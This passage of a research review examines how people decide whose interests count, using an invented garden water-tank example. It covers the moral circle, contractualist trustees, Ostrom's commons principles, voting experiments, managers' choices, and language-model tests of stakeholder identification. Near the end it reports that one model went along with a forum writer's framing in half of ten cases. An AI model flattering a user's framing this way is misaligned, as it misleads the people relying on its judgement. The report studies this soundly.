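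Judgements of moral standing may also influence beliefs about sentience, which would explain some of the link. The same review reports that people who are motivated to eat animals often deny that they can think and feel, while people who live with pets credit such animals with richer mental lives. Ana, who wants the midday water, may believe that frogs feel very little because she has already decided to take it. Her survey answers would then rate frogs low on both sentience and moral standing, as the hypothesis predicts, even though her belief about their sentience had not caused her judgement of their standing.

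Moral standing also protects humans and animals to different degrees. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reports that people apply weaker moral constraints against killing animals than against killing humans. The kind of harm may matter too. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* points out that the single scale of badness psychologists sometimes use for all intentional harms works less well for comparing nonlethal torture with painless death. A gardener might think it cruel to let tadpoles dry out slowly but see little wrong in killing them quickly, and a single score for how much frogs matter would hide that difference.

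### Distance and the moral circle

Sentience can't fully explain who people think counts morally, because they deny moral standing to some humans who can plainly suffer. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) describe research on the moral circle, the range of beings a person feels moral concern for. People tend to put family and close friends at the centre, then acquaintances, then members of other groups, with animals and nature further out. They tend to place murderers and terrorists outside the circle. Many put distant future generations at the outer edge or beyond it.

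In *Future generations hold the lowest moral standing* (2026), Capozzoli, Law and Syropoulos compared future generations with present-day groups that already receive little concern, including human outgroups, animals and plants. Lewis (2026) reports in *Getting Philosophical*, a digest of new research for the magazine National Affairs, that future generations consistently received less concern than these groups across 15 studies. The result held both when participants could give unlimited concern and when more concern for one group meant less for another, and even among people who normally care about all future generations.

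Capozzoli and colleagues attribute the low position of future generations to an exceptional psychological distance from the self, here and now. Doubts about sentience can't explain it, because nobody doubts that the gardeners of 60 years' time will feel thirst. The wording may also contribute, since "future generations" is an abstraction, and Ana might care a great deal about a particular grandchild who hopes to take over her plot.

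People can also give less weight to future lives because they are unsure of saving them, which is different from thinking that those lives matter less. *The probabilistic price of life across time* (2024), listed on the *Publications* page of the Morality Lab at Boston College, reports in its subtitle that generational and probabilistic distance make a life today worth more than ten tomorrow. Another paper on the list, still in press, reports that Americans underestimate how much their country cares about future generations. If gardeners make the same mistake, Ana could imagine a meeting where nobody mentions the spring, when several people at a real meeting would.

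A person's moral circle may also change with the kind of relationship they have in mind. *How Does Type of Moral Responsibility Affect the Extent of the Moral Circle?* (2025) examines this possibility using relational models theory, which distinguishes four basic ways of relating to others. In communal sharing, people pool what they have and give according to need. In authority ranking, superiors direct their subordinates and owe them protection. In equality matching, people keep things even, for instance by taking turns, and in market pricing, they use rates and proportions.

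If the gardeners think of sharing the water as taking turns, frogs and future gardeners are hard to include, because neither can return a favour. Both are easy to include if the gardeners think of themselves as guardians of the place. A person might therefore have no fixed list of beings that count, and her survey answer could depend on which relationship the question brought to mind.

### Political differences over victims

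Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* that much political disagreement about morality comes from different "assumptions of vulnerability", or beliefs about who is especially exposed to harm and mistreatment. For example, two people can agree that frogs matter but disagree about whether midday watering endangers them. The researchers sort possible victims into four clusters: the Environment, the Othered, the Powerful and the Divine.

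In twelve studies, these assumptions predicted moral judgements, implicit attitudes and charitable behaviour. They also explained the link between ideology and moral judgement, usually better than moral foundations theory did. According to that theory, liberals and conservatives differ because they rely on different basic concerns, such as purity or loyalty as well as harm. Womick and colleagues argue that both sides care about harm but see different victims. Liberals tend to divide the world into vulnerable groups and invulnerable oppressors, while conservatives play down differences between groups and see vulnerability as more individual and evenly spread.

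Womick and colleagues also ran experiments in which changing people's assumptions changed those people's moral evaluations, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. Their theory belongs to the same tradition as the 2012 paper, and Gray is an author of both, so a repeat of the comparison by defenders of moral foundations theory would be useful.

For shared resources, the finding suggests that some arguments about whose interests count are really about who is affected. Suppose half the plots belong to recent immigrants, and the gardeners are discussing a general exception for people with inflexible jobs. One gardener may assume that the immigrants will lose out as a group, while another may want to know which individuals will find the tank empty. Meter readings could settle part of this dispute. They wouldn't help if the gardeners were arguing about whether the exception insults sacred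 ground, because it is unclear what anyone could measure.

### What a rating leaves out

A rating of moral concern is evidence about whether someone or something is eligible to be a stakeholder, not about whether that party's consent is necessary. Most people would presumably put a baby near the centre of the moral circle, but nobody asks a baby for permission. If a convicted murderer owned the pump, his ownership would give him a veto over Ana's use of it, even if she placed him outside the circle.

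A rating also doesn't settle a conflict, because the answer depends on how much each party stands to lose as well as how much it counts. In an invented example, Ana gives the frogs a weight of 0.2 and herself a weight of 1. If using the midday water would benefit her by 1 and harm the frogs by 10, their weighted loss of 2 outweighs her gain of 1. Surveys in which concern for one group reduces concern for another come closer to a real conflict, but they still leave out what each group would gain or lose.

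The survey also lists the frogs, so a participant's score doesn't show whether she would notice them without a prompt. She may give them a fairly high score and still never think of them when she wants to water her beans. The Hank experiments have the same limitation, because the story mentioned the neighbour. The charitable behaviour that Womick and colleagues measured is more informative in one respect, since giving to charity costs people something.

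### The challenge to agreement-based theories

Many people seem to think that the welfare of animals and future people matters at least a little, and they sometimes judge an act wrong because of what it does to either group. Lloyd objects that this is awkward for a bargaining theory, which explains moral judgements by the terms that the parties would accept for mutual benefit. Animals and future people have nothing to offer or withhold, so the other parties would lose nothing by leaving them out, and the theory therefore predicts no concern for them at all.

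The surveys only partly support this argument. A bargaining theory would roughly predict the very low position of future generations, since people who do not exist yet have no bargaining power. However, animals have no bargaining power either, and people show more concern for them than for future generations, so something other than power must explain that order.

Levine and colleagues had anticipated some of this in the article Lloyd was discussing. They concede that their theory does not cover some moral commitments, such as those of parents to their children, which natural selection probably explains better. They suggest three extensions for other cases, mainly those involving distant strangers. People may overextend a habit that works with bargaining partners, as when a shopkeeper treats a tourist as courteously as his regular customers. They may treat the powerless well to show others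 that they would make good partners. Or they may reason like the parties to Rawls's agreement, behind a veil of ignorance.

The habit explanation accounts for concern for tourists better than concern for frogs. If concern spills over from bargaining partners, it should extend most readily to beings that resemble them. A good partner needs to be able to manage social relationships, which is part of what Jaeger and Bosten call agency, yet they found that sentience was more closely related to moral standing. The explanation doesn't most naturally predict this result, but the result doesn't refute it, since beings that feel pain resemble a neighbour in that respect too.

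The reputation theory has a different weakness, which is that being kind to frogs would impress Ana's neighbours mainly if they already thought frogs mattered, and the theory would still have to explain why they did. According to the title of a Morality Lab paper in press, altruistic concerns, not reputational ones, drive human prosociality across the world.

The veil of ignorance handles future people fairly well. If Ana did not know which generation she belonged to, she would have a selfish reason to protect the spring. But the veil would protect the frogs only if she also had to consider that she might be a frog, which already assumes that frogs belong among the parties.

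It is reasonable to extend the theory in some places and mark its limits in others, as Levine and colleagues also do in their reply to the commentaries, because they never claimed that it covers all of morality. But each extension adds something to the idea of a bargain, and it matters which extension they use.

*Contractarian partiality, contractualist impartiality, and the question of falsifiability*, another of the 27 commentaries, contrasts Gauthier's self-interested tradition with Scanlon's impartial one. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar criticise Levine and colleagues for conflating the two by calling both "contractualism".

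The distinction matters because the two traditions can give opposite answers. If the parties are partial to themselves, the frogs get nothing, but if they are impartial, someone might have to justify the dry pool on the frogs' behalf. A theory that could use either version after seeing the results would fit both people who care about frogs and people who don't, so neither result would count against it.

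Levine and colleagues could avoid this problem by stating in advance when people bargain and when they judge impartially. In experiments by Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman, observers favoured the stronger party when a division required agreement and the weaker party when it was a donation, which suggests one rule. Whatever the gardeners leave for frogs or later generations is a donation, so under this rule people should judge these cases mostly by need. The low ratings for future generations would then need another explanation.

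### Trustees for absent parties

One way to include those who cannot negotiate is to imagine a trustee negotiating for them. Scanlon considered this for animals in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Ana would then ask what a trustee for the frogs could reasonably reject. Rawls had earlier suggested that the parties to his agreement choose on behalf of family lines, which gives them a reason to care about later generations. Finneron-Burns set out to develop a comprehensive contractualist theory of obligations to future generations in *What we owe to future people* (2024), according to her entry in the PhilPeople directory.

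The trustee fits Scanlon's theory fairly well, because the theory judges a principle by the reasons against it, and somebody else can state those reasons for a frog. In a self-interested bargain, the gardeners have no clear reason to let the trustee in, since the frogs can't punish them for refusing. The gardeners would have to think already that the frogs mattered, and then the agreement would not explain the frogs' standing.

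Even if the gardeners include the trustee, the Nash product gives a strange result. Suppose Ana again gains 6 and Ben 2, and the frogs take Carla's place with a loss of 1. Ana can carry water to the pool, which leaves her worse off by e and the frogs better off by e. As with Carla, the Nash product is highest when e is 3.5, which leaves Ana and the frogs each 2.5 better off overall. Few gardeners would think the frogs should gain as much from the deal as Ana.

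Economists also use a weighted version of the formula, which could allow for the frogs' lower standing. If Ana and Ben each have a weight of 1 and the frogs have a weight of w, the best deal is the one with the largest value of

2(6 − e)(e − 1)ʷ

The solution is e = (1 + 6w) / (1 + w). With w = 0.25, Ana spends 2 on the frogs, so she gains 4 and they gain 1. As w approaches zero, e approaches 1, which exactly offsets the frogs' loss. It never falls below 1, because the trustee would refuse any deal that left the frogs worse off.

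In the trustee account, giving the frogs a lower weight reduces their share of the gains but does not let anyone else's benefit outweigh a loss to them. People apply weaker constraints to killing animals, which suggests that ordinary judgement is more permissive than this. A welfare account can easily allow for that, since it can give a frog's suffering a small weight in the total and doesn't need the frog's agreement. An experiment could compare the two accounts by varying whether an extra benefit goes to the gardeners or to the frogs. If people are imagining a trustee with a veto, only a benefit to the frogs should make the dry pool acceptable. If they are adding up welfare, a large enough benefit to the gardeners should also make it acceptable.

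Future people pose a further difficulty because a trustee needs to know how they would fare without the deal. Attfield (2019), in *Futurity, selves and further organisms*, mentions the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Large decisions change who meets whom and when they have children, and so change which people come to exist. If a water policy has this effect, the people who later live with a weak spring would never have been born under a better policy. They are no worse off than they would have been, so strictly speaking none of them is an affected party, and the trustee has no baseline to bargain from.

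The trustee could instead speak for whoever holds the plots, rather than for particular people. That seems sensible and is probably close to what most gardeners would mean by "the people who come after us". But the trustee would then defend a standard of decent treatment, such as a working spring for every generation, rather than a deal that benefits a particular person. Attfield also notes that we can predict future needs only to a limited extent. Gardeners in 60 years may have piped water and not need the spring.

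People can also misjudge what an imagined trustee would accept. Mullen and Bauman describe naive realism, the tendency to see oneself as rational and objective and to expect others to share one's view. In an ordinary dispute, someone who misjudges the other side may have her proposal rejected, which can prompt her to think again. Frogs and unborn gardeners can't reject a proposal, so if Ana decides that a bucket of water on Sundays would satisfy the frogs' trustee, no refusal will prompt her to reconsider, though another gardener might.

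Trustees would also disagree with one another. Palmer and Fischer (2019), in *Just policy paralysis?*, respond to a proposal that policy should include the interests of present and future generations of humans and nonhumans. They point out deep conflicts of interest between and within these groups. At the tank, the frogs' trustee would want the herons kept away from the pool, the herons' trustee would object, and a trustee for later gardeners might want the pool drained to make room for vegetables.

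## Field and group studies of who gets a say

When a group shares a pasture or an irrigation canal, somebody has to decide whose cows may graze and who may speak at meetings. Researchers have studied such groups in the field and set up small ones in the laboratory. They have also studied managers, who regularly have to choose between competing claims.

### Ostrom's design principles

In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) looked for what long-lasting systems of shared resources have in common. She examined mountain meadows and forests in the Swiss village of Törbel, common land in three Japanese villages, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The rules differed from place to place, so she proposed eight more general design principles.

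Two of the principles summarized in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* concern membership. One requires clear boundaries around the resource and around the people or households with a right to harvest from it. The other, on collective choice, requires that most people affected by the rules on harvesting and protection belong to the group that can change them.

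These two groups need not be the same. Suppose that in a village like Törbel, only certain households may send cows to the common meadow. Another family keeps no cows but drinks from a stream below the meadow, and the stream stays clean because a rule limits the herd's size. The family has no grazing rights, so it falls outside the boundary around the users. But the rule affects the family, so it seems to have a claim to help decide whether the herd may grow. Dora is in the same position at the tank, since she draws no water but her hedge depends on the midday rule.

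The word "most" makes this claim fairly weak. If the midday rule affects only Dora and the 12 gardeners, the gardeners can satisfy the principle without giving her a say, because 12 of the 13 people affected already have one. The principle also gives nobody a veto, so in the version of the garden where nine gardeners want midday water, they could give Dora a vote and still outvote her.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management*, analysed 91 studies evaluating the principles and found them well supported. According to the blog post *Revisiting Ostrom's Design principles for community-based Natural Resource Management*, they also split three of the principles in two, including the one on boundaries. It makes sense to separate the boundary of the resource from the boundary of its users, because the gardeners may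 know who has a plot without knowing where the overflow goes.

However, the principles describe what helps an institution last, and a group can last partly because it keeps people out. Fewer households on the meadow means more grass for each, and a smaller meeting finishes sooner. A membership list from a field study is therefore poor evidence of whose interests the members think they should count. The gardeners could all believe that Dora's hedge matters and still keep her off the committee because the meetings already run late. To find out, researchers would have to ask members privately who they think should be included and compare the answers with the list.

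### Voting on the rules of a common pool

In laboratory experiments, researchers can vary who makes the rules while keeping the resource the same. Ostrom collaborated on one such experiment, which DeCaro, Janssen and Lee (2015) describe in *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*. The researchers divided 160 students at Indiana University into 40 groups of four. Each student moved a circle around a screen to collect tokens worth two cents each. New tokens grew faster where there were already many, so a group that harvested too quickly had less to collect. If a group took every token, nothing grew back until the next round.

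The groups played nine four-minute rounds, the first three without a rule. In the last six, every group had a conservation rule, such as waiting 60 seconds before harvesting or staying in one's own quarter of the field. Half the groups voted on their rule, and the option with the most nominations won. The experimenters imposed rules on the other half, matching them to those the voting groups had chosen. In half the groups of each kind, members could also punish one another, but only during the middle three rounds, by paying one token to take two from somebody else.

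| Condition | Harvest after the rule began | Time until the pool ran out, last three rounds | Group harvest per round, last three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted rule, with punishment | Rose most | About 210 seconds | 280 tokens |
| Voted rule, no punishment | Rose | About 210 seconds | 256 tokens |
| Imposed rule, with punishment | No significant rise | About 125 seconds | 207 tokens |
| Imposed rule, no punishment | Rose | About 210 seconds | 267 tokens |

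DeCaro and colleagues give a single figure of 210 seconds for the three better conditions. The harvests in the table are estimates from their regression, which adjusts for the type of rule.

Groups that voted and could punish did best, and they continued to cooperate after punishment ended. Groups that could punish but had not chosen their rule did worst. In the last three rounds, their compliance with the rule dropped by 18% and they emptied the pool about as fast as if they had no rule. The evidence for this decline is limited, because harvests did not change significantly between the middle and last rounds. Each condition also had only ten groups, and those with punishment happened to harvest less even before the rules began, although adjusting for this did not change the results.

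Voting without punishment did no better than an imposed rule, apparently because so many people lost the vote. In 19 of the 20 voting groups, the winning rule had only two nominations out of four, so about half the members had wanted something else. Without punishment, the losers tended to break the rule and deplete the pool while the winners held back. The losers mostly complied when others could punish them, and their acceptance of the rule rose from 3.25 to 3.88 on a seven-point scale. The threat of punishment was apparently enough, since members punished one another only 66 times in the whole experiment.

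A losing voter had a say but no veto, though she could still wreck the agreement because she had access to the tokens. Carla, unlike Dora, could do the same at the tank by opening her tap at midday, which gives the other gardeners a practical reason to win her over.

Having a say also matters more in some places than in others. DeCaro and colleagues mention a community in Cuba that obeyed the rules for a shared solar power system without having helped make them, because the mayor was trustworthy and was an electrician. They also report that people who value authoritarian leadership cooperated well under top-down decisions, even when they disagreed with the rules.

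*Motivational foundations of communication, voluntary cooperation, and self-governance* (DeCaro, Janssen and Lee, 2021) reports a later experiment that gave 41 groups of four more freedom. After some rounds in silence, the members could talk, and most groups worked out their own agreements and ways of deciding. Groups that decided more democratically reported more trust and accepted their agreements more. Shaming and threats backfired, except in democratic groups. But the groups chose how to decide, so people who already got on well may have been more willing to give everyone a say.

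In both experiments, the researchers set the membership of each group at four people at computers, and nobody else depended on the tokens. A more direct test would add a fifth person who can't harvest but whose pay depends on how many tokens are left at the end. Before choosing a rule, the other four would decide whether to give her a vote. If they included her only when her vote could not change the result, this would suggest they were protecting their own advantage.

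### When people think a group should vote

Majority votes and consensus rules both give everyone in the group a say, but only a consensus rule gives each person a veto. People's preferences between the two are therefore some evidence about when they think one person's refusal should be enough to block a decision.

In *When should the majority rule?*, Bor, Mazepus and colleagues asked 690 people in Denmark, Hungary, India, Russia and the United States how a group of ten should settle a disagreement. In one story, seven people want to have dinner at a sushi restaurant, but the other three have fish allergies and want Italian food. In another, three people who sunburn easily don't want to spend the day at the beach. In the third, all ten have invested equally in a company, three have done all the work, and the group disagrees about how to divide the profits. Other participants read versions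 that said only that some people wanted one thing and some another. Everyone chose between voting, consensus, a leader's decision and chance.

| Choice | No information about numbers or stakes | Three people with more at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | 54% | 23% |
| Consensus | 25% | 51% |

Without a vulnerable minority, support for voting ranged from 44% in Russia to 65% in Denmark, roughly in line with how democratic the countries were. Adding the minority lowered support by between 26 and 38 percentage points in all five countries. Bor and colleagues used convenience samples, mainly of young, fairly affluent and liberal people, so these figures are weak evidence about the countries as a whole. The similarity of the drop across countries is more informative.

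The result suggests that people don't think a larger number should always win. It is less clear whether they wanted only the three people with allergies to have a veto, because consensus also gives one to the seven who like sushi, and the survey had no option that let only the people with the most to lose block the decision. The second version also revealed both how many people were on each side and why they cared. A version with seven people against three and little at stake would show how much of the shift was due to the stakes.

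The stories included nobody outside the group of ten, such as a neighbour who would hear the dinner party through the wall. Bor and colleagues describe other research that bears more directly on who belongs among the voters. Americans judged a vote that reduced women's rights to be less legitimate than one that protected them, and even less so when there were too few women among the voters. Both black and white participants found a vote that favoured white citizens less legitimate when fewer black citizens had taken part. So people do sometimes notice that an affected group is missing, at least when the decision is plainly about that group, unlike a decision about watering times that also affects hedges.

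In *Young children are more willing to accept group decisions*, Grocke, Rossano and Tomasello (2018) found that young children accepted a group's decision more readily when they had a say in it. This fits Mullen and Bauman's point about fair procedures.

Children's views about who may lose a vote seem to depend on the reason. In two small experiments, American children aged four to nine heard about invented towns that stopped some residents from voting or drinking water, and rated how fair this was from 1 (really unfair) to 4 (really fair). In the first experiment, with 41 children, the excluded residents either knew little about the town and made bad decisions or merely liked purple shoes. The children thought exclusion was unfair for either reason, with no clear difference between the two. They found it less unfair to take away the vote (1.74 on average) than the water (1.34).

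The second experiment, with another 41 children, replaced the ignorant residents with people who were mean and hurt others. The children rated excluding them at 2.52 on average, compared with 1.68 for excluding the people in purple shoes. The 2.52 average covers water as well as voting, so the children may have seen exclusion as a punishment. That would fit the surveys in which adults put murderers outside the moral circle. If Carla had once poisoned somebody's marrows, the other gardeners might think she had forfeited her say, even though a low tank would hurt her just as much.

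In these experiments the children had nothing to gain from excluding anyone. Children can be less impartial when a procedure affects their own side. Olivier, McCall and Dunham (2022) report in *Procedural (in)justice in children* that children chose procedures that favoured their own group. Bor and colleagues expect a similar bias in adults, who would probably favour whichever rule served their interests. A gardener who wants midday water may therefore sincerely think a vote is fair because she knows eight others agree with her.

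### How managers rank competing claims

Management researchers use "stakeholder" loosely, for any group with a stake in what an organisation does, and have asked how managers decide which of these groups to attend to. In 1997, Mitchell, Agle and Wood proposed that this depends on three attributes. According to the summary in *Stakeholder Theory and Managerial Decision-Making* (Reynolds, Schultz and Hekman, 2006), a group is more salient to managers the more powerful and legitimate it is, and the more urgent its claim.

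If Ben owns the tank, he has power and legitimacy. Carla has a legitimate claim because she cleans the filter, and an urgent one if her beans are wilting. Dora's claim may be just as urgent, but she has no power, and the gardeners may disagree about whether her claim is legitimate. On this model, she will probably get less attention than Ben or Carla.

Salience combines things that this report keeps separate. Power partly concerns who can block a decision, legitimacy is closer to whose interests ought to count, and urgency is about how soon someone needs an answer. A manager might attend to one group because it could start a strike and to another because she thinks it has been treated badly, and a single measure of salience would not distinguish these reasons. The model may describe well whom managers notice, but managers don't necessarily think the groups they neglect matter less.

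Reynolds and colleagues report that Agle and other researchers tested the stakeholder salience model in a study published in 1999. Chief executives who saw a group as powerful, legitimate and urgent also tended to see it as salient. The researchers found little evidence that salience affected profits, relations with employees and the community, or care for the environment. The same executives rated both the attributes and the salience, so a generally good opinion of a group could have raised both ratings.

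Reynolds and colleagues studied how managers handle several claims at once. In their first study, 93 MBA students advised a manager who had sold some of her firm's land for $100,000. She could put the money towards shareholder dividends, a scholarship programme run by employees, or a community youth programme. A week later, she sold another piece of land for the same amount, and the students advised her again.

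Reynolds and colleagues varied two things. The firm's vice president of accounting either encouraged the student to write a single cheque or told the student to divide the money freely. The three requests either had equal merit or one was clearly stronger, for example because the employees ran their programme well and the community group was mismanaged. The researchers measured how unevenly each student divided the money by taking the standard deviation of the three groups' totals in thousands of dollars. It is 0 if each group gets the same amount and 115.47 if one group gets all $200,000.

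| Condition | Average unevenness |
|---|---|
| One cheque encouraged | 92.25 |
| Free to divide the money | 76.39 |
| One claim stronger | 88.84 |
| Equal claims | 74.57 |

Students divided the money more evenly when they felt free to split it and when the claims were equally strong. Both differences were statistically significant, although the test statistics in the paper's text don't match those in its table. Students who chose to write a single cheque the first time could still even things out by giving the second cheque to a different group, and students did this more often when they were encouraged to write one cheque.

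The size of the scores casts doubt on Reynolds and colleagues' interpretation of the results as support for the view that managers try to balance the interests of everyone concerned. Giving $100,000 to each of two groups and nothing to the third produces a score of 57.7. The students' average was higher, at 61.07, even when they could divide the money freely among equally strong claims. Some of them may have split it evenly while others gave it all to one group, but as a whole they were far from dividing it equally.

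Shareholders did not get significantly better treatment than employees when their claim was the stronger one. This does not necessarily conflict with the experiments in which owners had a special position, because the study had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. The students also judged how much money each group should get, not whether the shareholders could forbid the manager to give anything away.

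In the second study, 87 managers on evening MBA courses judged the two ways of balancing claims. In one story, two employees each want eight hours of overtime, but only eight hours are available. One supervisor gives them four hours each. The other gives one employee all eight and promises the other employee eight hours in the future. Of the managers, 63% would rather work for the second supervisor. In another story, the managers found an oil company more ethical when it sided fully with the local government on one decision and with its employees on the next than when it compromised on both. But the two versions of this story also had different outcomes, which could have affected the ratings. The company that took turns built no housing on sensitive land, while the one that compromised built a smaller complex.

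These results make it harder to infer from one decision who counts. If only one gardener can use the tap at midday, Carla may get nothing today because her turn is tomorrow, and she may be content with that. Taking turns works less well for someone who deals with the group only once, such as a traveller who needs a bucket of water, because the group can't make it up to her in a later decision.

The participants in both studies had business training or experience. Their role as managers gave them duties, such as looking after shareholders' money, that Ana and other ordinary users of a shared resource don't have. As in the Hank experiments, the stories also listed the parties for participants.

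### Asking people to name others

Researchers and public agencies that want to consult the people who depend on a forest or fishery must first identify them. One widely used method, called snowball sampling, is to ask a few known users who else is involved, then ask everyone they name the same question. Interviewing usually stops when no one names anyone new.

Suppose an adviser first asks Ana who has an interest in the tank, then asks each person named. Ana names Ben and Carla, Ben names Ana and Carla, and Carla names only Ben. With no new names, the adviser stops at three people and misses Dora, whom nobody mentioned. If the adviser had started with Dora, she would have named Ben, who would have named the other two. Whether the adviser finds an isolated person can therefore depend on who is asked first.

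Interviewing more people helps only if they know different things. If each of 12 gardeners independently had a 10% chance of naming Dora, the chance that none of them would name her would be 0.9¹², or about 28%. But the gardeners are likely to overlook her for the same reason, such as never having walked to the bottom of the slope. If they either all name her or all miss her, the chance of missing her stays at 90% however many are interviewed.

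The wording of the question also affects whom people name. They name the gardeners when asked "Who uses the tank?", but are more likely to name Dora when asked "Who would notice if it ran dry?" and might name only Ben when asked "Whose permission would you need?" An adviser who asked just one of these questions could mistake a list of users, or of people with a veto, for a list of everyone affected. People may also leave out a neighbour whose objections would be inconvenient, and the adviser can't easily tell whether they did so on purpose or forgot.

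The adviser could start several chains with people who don't know one another, or begin with the water instead of the gardeners. Following the overflow downhill would lead to Dora's hedge without anyone having to name her. But this would find only the people the water reaches, and would miss a complaint about favouritism.

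## Tests of language models on finding the affected parties

An adviser who has interviewed all the gardeners could describe the tank to a language model and ask who has an interest in it. The model might suggest somebody living below the overflow, whom no gardener had mentioned. How far the adviser should rely on the model depends on three abilities, and it could have one without the others. The first is listing the affected parties, in this case Ana, Ben, Carla and Dora. The second is identifying who has a veto. Ben can refuse because he owns the tank, while Dora perhaps can't, even if she has more to lose. The third is predicting agreement, which requires working out what each of them would accept, such as how many vegetables Carla would want in return for a lower water level in the tank at three o'clock.

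### Labelling the people in a story

Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, studied how people revise a moral judgement after seeing how others voted, using 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask readers whether they were in the wrong. A few involve shared resources. One poster had refused to let someone whose children were waiting cut in front, and another had turned off a dryer because its user had taken out the poster's unfinished laundry.

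Chen and colleagues had a model, gpt-5.6-luna, label the affected parties in every post to check whether it mattered who bore the consequences. The model could choose any of five categories: the author, family and partners, friends, regular contacts such as neighbours, and strangers. It also recorded whether the dilemma affected a child, another vulnerable person, or nobody especially vulnerable. The model labelled each post three times, and the researchers kept the labels that appeared at least twice. Three people then coded a random sample of 50 posts.

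The researchers scored the labels with a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of chosen labels that are right, with recall, the share of right labels that somebody chose:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the right answer for the tank is Ana, Ben, Carla and Dora, and a model lists only the first three, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.86. A model could therefore score well on every case while always missing the person everyone else also misses.

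| Task | Who labelled | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected parties | Average coder | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Affected parties | Model | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Anyone vulnerable | Average coder | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Anyone vulnerable | Model | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| A child | Average coder | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| A child | Model | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

Chen and colleagues treated the majority vote of the three coders as the right answer. They compared each coder with that majority and do not describe leaving out the coder's own vote, which makes the coders look better than they were. If three people chose every label by coin toss, any two would agree half the time, but each would agree with the majority three quarters of the time, because a coder is in the minority only when both of the others disagree with her. The model had no vote, so its score of 0.92 is more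 impressive than the coders' 0.91, although a difference of 0.01 on 50 posts is too small to be meaningful.

Both scores are also less impressive than they look, because the categories are easy to guess. Of the 135 posts, the model labelled the author as affected in 134 and family in 73%. Someone who labelled every post "author and family" without reading it would choose 270 labels, and about 233 of them would match the model's 301. If F1 pools all the labels, that person would score about 0.82.

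The model did worse at identifying vulnerable people. It found everyone the majority of coders had found, but the majority rejected nearly half of its labels. One coder had a similar pattern, with a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 1.00, so the model may have applied a broader idea of vulnerability than the other two coders. When looking for stakeholders, including too many people is a better mistake than missing some, because it is easier to remove a name from a list than to notice that one is missing.

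A category also doesn't show which people are affected, or how many. In the queue dilemma, the label "stranger" is correct whether the coder meant the parent who wanted to cut in or customers further back. A post that affects the poster's wife and two sisters gets the single label "family", so a model that overlooked both sisters would still be scored as correct.

Chen and colleagues also told the model not to speculate about facts missing from the post. That was sensible for their purpose, but the person writing the post is a party to the conflict and chooses whom to mention. If Ana wrote about the tank and left out the slope, a model that followed the instruction would leave out Dora and still get a perfect score. The study therefore shows that a model can sort the people in a story into broad groups about as well as people can, but it provides little evidence about whether the model would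 notice someone the writer left out.

### Asking for longer lists

Another approach is to ask the model to name more stakeholders. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) prompted models to work through a dilemma as a story. The model introduces the main character, lists the stakeholders, follows each option at least two steps ahead, states what is uncertain, and only then decides. They tested the prompt on 100 everyday dilemmas with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of them budget versions. When they only asked the models to think step by step, 15% to 31% of answers named at most one stakeholder. With the story prompt, at most 1.2% did.

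The original prompt set no minimum number of stakeholders. Cooper and Velásquez had another model rewrite it repeatedly, using a score that rewarded naming up to four stakeholders and expressing uncertainty. One of the resulting prompts required at least five stakeholders, and another required at least six and asked for future generations to be included. A judge model counted the stakeholders in the answers.

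| Model | Average count, no minimum | At least five | At least six |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 7.20 | 6.24 | 6.90 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | 5.04 | 6.22 | 6.57 |
| grok-4-1-fast-reasoning | 5.01 | 6.61 | 7.82 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 5.66 | 6.92 | 7.15 |

Requiring at least five names raised the count by between one and two names on average for three of the models. The count fell for gpt-5.4-nano, which had already averaged about seven names, though that average comes from only 30 answers.

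Some of the extra names might come from writing more, since the story prompt made most models' answers several times longer. When Cooper and Velásquez adjusted for length, the advantage over ordinary step-by-step answers remained for the OpenAI and xAI models but disappeared for both Anthropic models. They also tried a wordier step-by-step prompt that asked for every relevant perspective, with a length limit based on the story answers. This almost eliminated answers with at most one stakeholder, but the story prompt still produced clearly longer lists of stakeholders on three of the four models. With the minimum of six, the lists mostly grew even though answers were shorter than under the original story prompt.

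These results don't show that the lists were better, because the score gave no penalty for naming somebody with nothing at stake, and no human checked the lists. In one dilemma, a project manager's crucial colleague falls seriously ill. The ordinary answer mentioned only the colleague, while the story answer got credit for six stakeholders: the manager, the colleague, the team, a sponsor, the customers and "compliance". The customers are a useful addition, but compliance doesn't seem to have any interests of its own. Two judge models gave exactly the same count only 56% of the time, although their counts were usually close.

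There is no good evidence that the longer lists improved the judgements either. The dilemmas have no agreed answers, so Cooper and Velásquez could not score the decisions as right or wrong. They looked for benefits in tests of flattery and harmful behaviour instead, but the models already did so well on most of these that they had little room to improve. The closest evidence of better judgement comes from ten forum posts whose writers other readers had found to be at fault. claude-haiku-4-5 went along with the writer's framing in five of the ten with the ordinary prompt and in none with the story prompt. However, the sample is very small, and the story prompt changed much more than the list of stakeholders.

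The short lists may not be a lasting problem. Cooper and Velásquez give conflicting figures for how often gpt-5.4-nano had at first listed only one stakeholder, about 15% and about 30%. When they gave it the ordinary prompt again on 30 of the dilemmas, a day after the main run, none of its answers did so. They suspect that the company had updated the model. A published failure rate could therefore be out of date by the time an adviser relies on it.

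Asking for the list still seems to make some difference. When Cooper and Velásquez removed only the instruction about stakeholders from the story prompt, claude-sonnet-4-6 named fewer stakeholders. When answers with and without the instruction were paired at random, the one with it had the longer list about 70% of the time, counting ties as half.

### Predicting what people would accept

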